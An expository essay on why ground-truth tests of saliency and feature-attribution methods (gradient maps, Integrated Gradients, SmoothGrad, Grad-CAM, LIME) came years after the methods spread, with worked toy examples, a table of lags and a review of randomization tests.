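# Why ground-truth evaluation of saliency methods arrived years after the methods spread

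## What saliency methods compute and what it means to test them against a known answer

Saliency methods are procedures for marking the parts of an input that a neural network relied on to produce an output. For a photograph, the result is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance and is usually drawn as a heatmap. Saliency maps are the image case of feature attribution, the general task of scoring every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its contribution to a model's output.

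People use saliency maps to find faults that accuracy figures don't show. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network trained to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Since cancer is more common there, the network may learn to use the timestamp to predict cancer. A correct saliency map should reveal this.

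### From class score to map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a number, called the class score, for each class it can recognise. Its answer is the class with the highest score. S(x) is the score of one chosen class, say "gazelle", on the image x, and xᵢ is the value of a single pixel. Networks commonly convert the scores into probabilities, but a class's probability can rise only because the scores of other classes fall, so several saliency methods use the raw score.

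The best-known early method for deep image classifiers is the gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any one image, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The map is therefore

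Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The derivative measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. A colour pixel has three values, so the method computes three results and keeps the largest. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

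A derivative describes only how the score responds to very small changes in an image, so it can miss pixels that matter when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Several later methods were designed to fix one of these two faults.

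Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. But a pixel with the value zero always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

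Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the image with a baseline input x′, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of features:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method averages the derivative for each pixel along a straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The result is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output.

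SmoothGrad deals with the noise. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map for each copy and averages them:

(1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which has no such formula in terms of S because it alters the backward pass. At each ReLU, it lets the signal through only if the unit was active for this image and the signal coming back is positive. The pictures are sharp, but their values are no longer the derivative of the score.

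Grad-CAM works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids Aₖ, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average derivative of the score with respect to its cells, add the grids up and discard negative values:

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ is the mean of ∂S/∂Aₖ over the cells of grid k

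In the networks they used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so the map looks like a soft blob once software stretches it to the size of the image.

LIME needs no derivatives at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of patches and record the model's output f(z) for each altered image z. They then fit a simple linear model g that uses only a few patches, by making

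Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where π(z) gives more weight to images that resemble the original. The weights of g are the scores of the patches.

### Four pixels and a known answer

These formulas can produce different maps for the same network and photograph, and looking at the photograph doesn't show which map is correct. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) explains that "we do not know which input features are in fact important to a model". *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the correct explanation is ill-defined on real datasets, because it depends on the inner logic of the trained network, which nobody knows beforehand. Ground-truth evaluation avoids this problem by testing the method on a case where the experimenter knows beforehand which features the model uses, or which it cannot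 use.

The smallest useful case has four pixels. Let the model compute

S(x) = 3·x₁

and ignore x₂, x₃ and x₄. Suppose that x₁ is the corner with the timestamp and that the other three pixels show the patient's lung. Take the image x = (2, 5, 1, 4). Its score is 3 × 2 = 6 and its derivatives are (3, 0, 0, 0), so gradient times input gives

(2 × 3, 5 × 0, 1 × 0, 4 × 0) = (6, 0, 0, 0)

This map can be marked by the share of total importance, ignoring signs, that falls on the pixels the model uses, a measure that Zhou and colleagues apply to real images. Here the share is 6/6. A method that simply copies the brightness of the image returns (2, 5, 1, 4), and its share is 2/12, or 17 per cent. The other 83 per cent is error, because it lies on pixels that never affect the model's score. This marking does not depend on anyone's judgement of how the map looks. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise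 require, as an axiom, that a variable receive zero if the function does not depend on it.

In this example, the plain gradient gives x₁ a score of 3 and gradient times input gives it 6. Neither is wrong, because the gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contribution. If x₁ is 0, the gradient still marks the corner, while gradient times input returns a blank map. Whether the blank map is a mistake depends on what the user wanted to know. The known answer therefore determines which pixels may carry importance, but the exact amounts depend on how importance is defined. The test is also very easy. Because the model has no ReLUs, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad return the same (3, 0, 0, 0) as the gradient, so passing is little evidence of how any of them would perform on a deep network.

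Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. In this example, a doctor would probably prefer the map (0, 5, 1, 4), which covers the lung, to (6, 0, 0, 0), which highlights an empty-looking corner, even though the preferred map is entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies.

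### Where known answers come from

Researchers have three main ways to obtain a known answer for something larger than four pixels.

One way to get a known answer is to plant a signal, a feature that the experimenter adds to the data so that the model must, or must not, rely on it. If the experimenter only adds a watermark to one class of images, the network could still use whatever it used before. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the original evidence unreliable first. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so at r = ½ nothing in the original image predicts the label. They then add the watermark to the images of one class. A network that still reaches near-perfect accuracy on new images must be using the watermark or its absence, so the watermark's region counts as a correct place for importance on the unmarked images too. Experimenters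 can also plant a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, which should receive less and less importance as the network's accuracy rises. In both cases, the experimenter infers what the network uses from its accuracy, and the inference fails if some other clue to the label has survived.

A white-box test removes that doubt by applying the method to a model simple enough that its features can be read off directly, as with 3·x₁. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on product reviews, limited them to at most ten features for any one review, and counted how many of those features each explanation recovered. But such simple models don't need explaining, and a method that does well on them could still do badly on a deep network.

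The remaining approach keeps the deep network and ensures that certain features cannot have influenced the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, pass each one through the network separately and give each its own final classification step. The score for the top left photograph then has no connection to the other three, so any importance a map assigns to them is an error. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class, whether or not the model used it. The test rules out three quarters of the image but doesn't show which pixels matter in the remaining quarter.

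Much of the literature uses "ground truth" more loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures of explanation quality into 41 groups. Only two groups, white-box checks (12 references) and ground-truth datasets (119 references), require a case with a known answer. The larger group includes datasets in which people marked the regions they considered relevant, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such marks tend to reflect plausibility. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about how the data arose from ground truth about which features influence the model's prediction, including features it should not use. Only the second kind can show whether a saliency map is faithful to the model.

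### Tests that do without one

Three other kinds of test are common, and none of them requires anyone to know what the model uses.

A localisation score measures how well a map locates the object, often by comparing the map with a hand-drawn box. Selvaraju and colleagues, for instance, checked whether the brightest point of a map fell on the object. The box describes the image. In the four-pixel example, a box around the lung contains none of the importance in the correct map (6, 0, 0, 0), but 10/12 of the importance in the brightness copy.

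In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the features that a saliency method ranks highest and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls, in some versions after retraining the model. This works well in the four-pixel case, where setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 6 to 0 and deleting the lung changes nothing. It works less well when features can substitute for each other. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that responds if either of two features is present. When an input has both, removing either one first leaves the output unchanged, so the test wrongly counts that feature as useless.

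*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced randomization tests, which check whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's weights, or when the network trains on shuffled labels. If the map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned, and the method is unfit for any task that depends on that. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation failed and the plain gradient passed. Passing does not show that a map is faithful, because sensitivity to the weights is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, suppose a faulty program computes the gradient correctly but writes every value one pixel too far to the right. For the model 3·x₁, it returns (0, 3, 0, 0). If a random −1 replaces the weight 3, it returns (0, −1, 0, 0). The program passes because the map changed, but both maps put all the importance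 on a pixel the model ignores.

The four-pixel test needs only a linear model, and Simonyan and colleagues had already used one to motivate the gradient map in December 2013. But tests of the main image methods against known answers became common only from about 2018, when the methods were already widely used.

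## What was late and what was not: tests with known answers before 2018

Whether tests with known answers came late depends on which ones count. By 2003, ten years before the gradient map, researchers in hydrology and ecology were using artificial data to check what neural networks had learned. The inventors of some image methods also ran known-answer tests, on text or DNA. For several of the best-known image methods, independent tests took years to arrive.

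### Dates and lags

The oldest method in the table below is the deconvolutional network (DeConvNet), from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It starts from a unit inside the network and runs the network's operations backwards to draw the pattern that activated the unit. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues published in July 2015, also works backwards, dividing the class score among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions until every pixel has a share.

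The tests come from six papers. Shrikumar and colleagues planted patterns in DNA sequences in May 2016, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) followed with a larger simulation the next April. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) used images of 25 pixels, and *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) used a linear model with two inputs. For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote captions onto photographs. They first posted the paper in November 2017, and its June 2018 version describes the test. The latest of the six is Yang's 2019 benchmark, which was built from photographs. Less-read papers may contain earlier tests, so these dates are upper limits on when such tests first appeared.

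| Method | Appeared | Known-answer test by others, no later than | Material | Lag, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | Nov 2013 | May 2017, Kindermans and colleagues | linear model, two inputs | 3 years 6 months |
| Gradient map | Dec 2013 | May 2017, Kindermans and colleagues | linear model, two inputs | 3 years 5 months |
| Guided backpropagation | Dec 2014 | Apr 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues | DNA | 2 years 4 months |
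| LRP | July 2015 | May 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues (through an equivalent method) | DNA | 10 months |
| LIME | Feb 2016 | Mar 2017, *Right for the Right Reasons* | 25-pixel images | 1 year 1 month |
| Grad-CAM | Oct 2016 | July 2019, Yang | photographs | 2 years 9 months |
| Integrated Gradients | Nov 2016 | Apr 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues | DNA | 5 months |
| SmoothGrad | June 2017 | Nov 2017 to June 2018, Kim and colleagues (three shared authors) | photographs with captions | 5 to 12 months |

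The lags differ mainly because the methods appeared over more than three and a half years, while most of the tests fell within a span of about two years. "Years after" is accurate for the DeConvNet, the gradient map, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, but not for Integrated Gradients, which had an outside test within five months.

Two of the short lags are weaker than they look. LRP's ten-month lag depends on a proof by Shrikumar and colleagues that LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. Kindermans and colleagues examined LRP by name 22 months after its publication, but their team included Klaus-Robert Müller, one of LRP's inventors. Kim, Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas were on both the team that introduced SmoothGrad and the team that tested it.

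Only three of the eight tests used images, and in one of those the images had 25 pixels. For guided backpropagation, the earliest known test on images with a known answer is in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, which Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars posted in December 2017. But the version that describes the test dates from March 2019, so the test came between three years and four years and three months after the method. The table omits the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, from October 2018, because they need no known answer. Broader comparisons on images came later. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) tested ten methods in seven settings, and Rao and colleagues published a test using a grid of photographs in 2022.

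### Simulated data in ecology

Ecologists use neural networks to predict quantities such as the abundance of a species from measurements of its habitat, and they want to know which measurements matter. In 2003 the journal *Ecological Modelling* published a comparison of eight methods for finding out, using a real dataset. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that nobody knew the true importance of the variables in that dataset, so the comparison could not show which method was accurate. They generated artificial data from numerical relationships they had chosen, trained networks on it, and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking.

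The connection weight approach did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently put all the variables in the right order; the others found only the first few important variables or none. Garson's algorithm, which dates from 1991, did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

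A small network shows how the two can disagree. Garson's algorithm uses the sizes of the weights and ignores their signs. The connection weight approach multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products with their signs. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and two hidden units:

h₁ = 2A + B, h₂ = 2A, output = h₁ − h₂

The output equals B, so A has no effect. The connection weight approach gives A a score of 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 and B a score of 1. Garson's algorithm divides each hidden unit among the inputs by the size of their weights, ignoring the signs, so A receives two thirds of h₁ and all of h₂. Since the two hidden units count equally, A gets 83 per cent of the importance and B gets 17 per cent. The example shows that the most popular method could fail on a case simple enough to check by hand. However, real hidden units are not linear,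 and the example does not prove that ignoring the signs caused the poor result in the simulations.

Tests with known answers continued after 2004. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed scrambling one input at a time and measuring how much the network's predictions worsen. They tested the method on simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (collinear inputs rise and fall together). It ranked the inputs correctly on every dataset and did as well as or better than the connection weight approach, which had won a known-answer test on the same kind of data three years earlier.

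Ecology's test came early by date, but Garson's algorithm had been in circulation for 13 years when Olden and colleagues ranked it last, a longer delay than any in the table. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks*, a hydrology paper that lists Garson's algorithm among its keywords, used synthetic data in 2003 to examine what networks had learned. Even if that paper counts as the first test, the delay was 12 years. A widely used importance measure could therefore go without a published accuracy test for over a decade, even in a field without the visual appeal of heatmaps.

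### A true explanation to measure against

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, brought the known answer down to the level of single predictions, which is where saliency maps operate. Their method asks how a prediction would change if one feature were unknown. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the simplest version, which subtracts two probabilities:

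p(c | x) − p(c | x without feature i)

Here c is the class and x is the case. Since few models accept a missing value, the method substitutes each possible value of the feature and averages the model's outputs, giving more weight to common values. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko built five artificial datasets for which they could write down the true explanation, and scored each model's explanations by their distance from the true one.

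One dataset used parity, where the class depends on whether a count of ones is odd or even. Take six bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the class be "odd" when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is odd. The other three bits are irrelevant. For the case (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), a perfect model gives "odd" a probability of 1. If x₁ is unknown, the sum is as likely to be even as odd, so the probability drops to 0.5 and x₁ scores 0.5. The same holds for x₂ and x₃, while losing any of the last three bits changes nothing. The true explanation is

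(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)

Parity is a hard test because no single bit helps predict the class by itself. A model that weighs the bits separately, such as naive Bayes, always outputs 0.5, whichever bits are missing, so its explanation gives every bit a contribution of zero.

High accuracy does not guarantee an explanation close to the truth either. Imagine a network that has learned the parity rule but gives the wrong answer whenever the last three bits are all 1. It is right in seven cases out of eight, or 87.5 per cent. For the case above it answers correctly, but if x₄ were 1 it would answer wrongly, so with x₄ unknown its probability falls to 0.5. The explanation becomes

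(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)

and a quarter of the importance lies on an irrelevant bit. Yet this explanation describes the faulty network correctly. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko separated the two levels, explaining the domain and explaining the model, and a distance from the domain's truth can't tell a bad explanation method from a bad model. Olden and colleagues' similarity scores share this limit, because their true ranking came from the simulated data and not from the trained networks.

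### LIME on text and DeepLIFT on DNA

The white-box test in the LIME paper avoids that ambiguity because Ribeiro and colleagues could read off which words their small models used. They trained the models on 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews, and tested them on another 400 of each. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that the models used, for both logistic regression and decision trees and on both sets of reviews. A method that approximated the classifier and took the gradient of that approximation had low recall. Another method, which removed words one at a time, did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where changing one word often has no effect.

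Recall measures the share of the words a model used that appear in the explanation, and ignores any wrong words the explanation includes. If a model used three words in a review and LIME listed those three among ten, LIME's recall would be perfect even though seven of the listed words were wrong. The 90 per cent recall is strong evidence that LIME rarely missed words these small models used, but weaker evidence that it left out words they didn't use.

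In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to Inception, a Google image network, on a photograph for which its top guesses were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). LIME marked the fretboard as the reason for "electric guitar". They wrote that what the network had picked up on was "quite natural to humans" and that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier, but they did not check whether the network depended on the fretboard.

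"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment that planted a signal in photographs to test people. It used 20 training pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The resulting classifier predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment shows that a correct explanation can help people recognize a bad model. It does not measure how often LIME's explanations of image classifiers are correct, although the planted snow could have been used to test that too.

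The two DeepLIFT papers have the same split. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back to the inputs. In the 2016 version, Shrikumar and colleagues made DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to distinguish those containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one. DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores, while gradient times input missed GATA. The known answer was imperfect because any given four-letter string turns up by chance in about half of all random sequences of this length, and most of the network's mistakes came from patterns that had arisen in the random background. The paper also supported the result only with a plotted comparison of scores. For images, it only placed DeepLIFT's maps beside gradient maps for small photographs and left readers to judge by eye whether they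 were better.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a more thorough simulation in 2017. They used the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, which attach to DNA and regulate genes. They inserted up to three copies of a pattern at random places in each sequence. Equal numbers of sequences had both patterns, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting both patterns together, detecting GATA1 and detecting TAL1. A correct method should give TAL1 no credit on the GATA1 task, because TAL1 was equally common in sequences with and without GATA1.

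Guided backpropagation times input, which did better on DNA than plain guided backpropagation, gave TAL1 positive importance on that task. On the task that needed both patterns, it always found the strong TAL1 matches, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one version of DeepLIFT sometimes missed them. This variant would have ranked first in a test that counted only missed patterns. DeepLIFT's new version did best overall, in a test its own authors had designed.

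The 2017 paper used a deletion test on images of handwritten digits. The test erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another, and measured how much the network's scores changed. This was an advance on just showing saliency maps, but nobody knew beforehand which pixels the network used.

### Why these fields tested earlier

Explaining why ecology and genomics used known answers when image recognition seldom did was not the purpose of any of these papers. The best-documented reason is that simulation was already customary in those two fields. The library record of the 2007 ecology paper, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, lists "simulation" and "virtual ecology" among its subjects. In fisheries research, Megrey (2005) ran neural networks on controlled simulations as well as on real herring data and found spurious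 correlations even in the simulated data. In genomics, Shrikumar and colleagues could take their planted patterns from published statistical models of binding sites. Still, the long use of Garson's algorithm shows that researchers may be slow to run the right simulation even where simulating is customary.

Having few, named features probably also made these tests easier to build, though this is an inference. With five or ten variables, an experimenter can write down a rule, generate data from it and know from the rule which variables matter. An ear in a photograph is a group of pixels that changes place, size and colour from picture to picture, so no single input stands for it. The DNA tests count against giving this explanation much weight, though. Their sequences had 200 positions, the planted patterns varied in position and spelling, and no single input stood for "GATA1". Planting such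 a pattern is similar to pasting an object into a photograph.

A further inference is that nobody can judge a DNA map by eye. Readers can see at once whether a heatmap over a dog's face looks right, but scores over a row of A, C, G and T look equally meaningless whether they are right or wrong, unless the reader already knows which letters matter. The papers on LIME and DeepLIFT support this reading. In each, the same researchers checked text or DNA against a known answer but presented images in some other way, so ignorance of known-answer tests can't explain the difference.

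The method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offers a similar comparison, except that different authors did the later work. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to deep image networks by removing patches instead of single features and filling each gap with values that fit the surrounding pixels. They did not carry over the artificial datasets. Their main results were maps of images chosen from a small set, with randomly selected ones in an appendix, and they preferred their new way of filling gaps partly because the maps "concentrate more around the object". Each map took between 20 and 70 minutes to compute, depending on the network, so a large benchmark would have needed a lot of computing time, though a small one would not.

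These comparisons fit two explanations equally well. Researchers may have found the pictures so convincing that a known answer seemed unnecessary, or they may have seen no way to get a known answer for a photograph. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper is some evidence for the second, since it aimed for numerical results on images and settled for a deletion test.

### The image tests that did exist

In their survey of earlier work, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also place tests on tabular data before tests on images, and in 2026 they still describe synthetic image tests with known answers as recent. But a few image tests were circulating by the end of 2017 or soon after.

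*Right for the Right Reasons* used images of five by five pixels in four colours. Two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corner pixels all had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Only these seven of the 25 pixels could legitimately matter. The first network's explanations matched one rule. The experimenters then trained another network with a penalty for using the pixels those explanations had marked, and its explanations matched the other rule. When they penalised the use of both sets of pixels, accuracy fell to chance and the explanations turned to noise. The fall in accuracy is independent evidence that the explanations had identified the pixels the networks used.

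Kindermans and colleagues used an even smaller model, with two inputs. The first input is the quantity to predict plus some noise, y + ε, and the second is the noise alone, ε. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The gradient map, the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation all return those weights. Kindermans and colleagues counted this as a failure because only the first input contains anything about y. But the weights describe the model correctly, because it uses the second input to cancel the noise. Under the strict definition of a known answer about the model, the test therefore does not show that the three methods are wrong, and the lags in the table for the DeConvNet and the gradient map are too short.

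Kim and colleagues came closest to testing saliency maps the way people used them. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. The captions were always correct for some networks and often wrong for others. They measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to learn whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Part of the failure may lie with the readers, because the experiment tested the maps and their readers together.

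Oramas and colleagues drew artificial flowers whose class depended on the colour of one part, or on both the colour and which part had it. They then measured how much each heatmap overlapped that part. They believed theirs was the first dataset made for evaluating visual explanations. However, *Feature salience* (2026) warns that structures which stand out visually may inflate the scores of attribution methods, and a differently coloured petal could well be such a structure.

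When Smilkov and colleagues presented SmoothGrad in June 2017, they offered two visual comparisons instead of a quantitative evaluation. They wrote that there was no ground truth for evaluating the maps quantitatively, according to *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). That claim was fair for ordinary photographs but not for all images, since the 25-pixel test had appeared three months earlier.

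These early tests lacked independence from the methods they evaluated. The DeepLIFT papers, Kindermans and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Oramas and colleagues each introduced a method that beat the established ones on a test its inventors had chosen. *Right for the Right Reasons* did not propose a competing map, but it was mainly about how to train networks, and its known answer covered 25 pixels. Known-answer testing was therefore already in use, including by inventors on text, DNA and toy data. Independent tests of the popular methods came late, specifically tests on images with the kinds of networks that people were using the maps to explain.

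## Judging saliency maps by how they look

Researchers mostly judged a saliency map of a photograph by whether the highlighted pixels lay on the object. At first they tested this numerically. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, so they used their gradient maps to locate objects in the 2013 localisation challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had to draw a box around the object. The team treated the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30 per cent as samples of the background's. They then used a segmentation program to separate foreground from background by colour, and drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

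With five guesses per image, the method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winning entry's rate was 29.9 per cent, but it had learned from known object positions, while the gradient maps came from a network trained only on class labels. The method also did better than the fully supervised system that Simonyan and colleagues had entered the year before, which had an error rate of 50.0 per cent. This is a good result for finding objects, but weaker evidence about the maps. An image counts as an error if either the class or the box is wrong, and the network's five guesses did not include the correct class for 17.7 per cent of validation images. The box was therefore right for roughly two thirds of the images that the network classified correctly. Part of this result came from the colour segmentation, which Simonyan and colleagues added because a map might cover only the most distinctive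 part of an object. The score would also have been the same if the network had used none of the pixels inside the box.

A year later, Springenberg and colleagues used pictures instead of numbers to support a saliency method, guided backpropagation. Their paper is mainly about whether image networks need pooling layers, which shrink the grids inside a network, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. For that question they reported error rates in tables and trained extra networks to check that an improvement did not come merely from added parameters. For guided backpropagation they printed maps side by side and pointed to a "striking difference in image quality". This is partly justified because they wanted to reconstruct the pattern in an image that activates a given unit, and it is reasonable to want a reconstruction to be sharp. But sharpness is a poor guide to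 why a network answered "husky".

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues proposed two criteria for judging SmoothGrad's maps by eye. The first was visual coherence, which means that the map highlights only the object of interest. They also looked for discriminativity, so in a photograph with a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey. The team cited five earlier papers as precedents for judging maps this way, inspected a random sample of 200 images, and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

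Appearance also shaped the method. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range because it balanced making the map sharp against keeping the structure of the original image. They recommended about 50 noisy copies because more made little visible difference. On ImageNet they dropped the signs of the derivatives because the maps looked clearer, and they capped the most extreme values because without the cap a map could be almost entirely black. Choosing a noise level that keeps the structure of the photograph will tend to produce maps that resemble the photograph, whatever the network is doing.

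Smilkov and colleagues wrote that the scattered pixels in a gradient map might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove something true. They also gave a reason for smoothing that does not depend on how the map looks. The derivative for a single pixel can vary widely between two correctly classified images that people cannot tell apart, so a local average may be more informative than the value at one point. This is a good reason to average, but it does not show that the average picks out the right pixels. They judged the maps by eye because they saw no ground truth to test against, so their paper only partly supports the idea that attractive pictures held back testing.

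### The argument behind the pictures

None of these papers sets out why a map that covers the object should be correct. The reasoning seems to be this:

1. The model is accurate.
2. An accurate model relies on the object.
3. So a correct map marks the object.
4. So a map that marks the object is correct.

The first premise usually holds on average but often fails for a single picture. Simonyan and colleagues drew maps for the network's first guess on randomly selected test images, and that guess was wrong for 39.7 per cent of the validation images. So for a large minority of images, the class being explained was not the labelled one, although a wrong guess could still name something in the picture, because photographs can contain several objects.

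The second premise fails in two cases from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. This clue came with the dataset and was not planted by the researchers. The held-out posts contained it too, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

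The husky and wolf classifier is a similar case for photographs, except that Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose. It relied on snow, so a correct saliency map of it highlights the ground. Someone judging maps by visual coherence would reject that map and prefer an incorrect one that neatly outlined the husky. The two cases show that a classifier can score well without relying on the object, but not how often ordinary image networks do so, since one case is about text and the other was contrived.

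The third step does not always hold, even for a network that relies on the object. A network might recognise a husky only from its ears, and the correct map would then highlight just those two small patches. Simonyan and colleagues had allowed for this by using colour segmentation to spread each map over the whole object.

The last step is a logical error because it reverses the one before it. Even if every correct map marks the object, a map that marks the object may still be incorrect. The standard counterexample is an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, and found the two strikingly similar for some methods. The edges even coincided with features that seemed relevant to the predicted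 class, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will find the bird in both images.

### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

Adebayo and colleagues then used their two randomization tests to measure how much saliency maps depend on the network. In the weight test, they randomized the layers cumulatively from output to input, in 17 stages for Inception v3, and computed new maps at each stage. They also tried randomizing a single layer and leaving the others unchanged. Besides Inception v3, they tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing).

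For the label test, the smaller networks trained on shuffled labels until they predicted the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images, which they could do only by memorising them. They did no better than chance on new images.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the signs of the scores and one ignoring them, which check whether the pixels come in the same order of importance. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window. The fourth was a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images against random noise, and all four measures were near zero.

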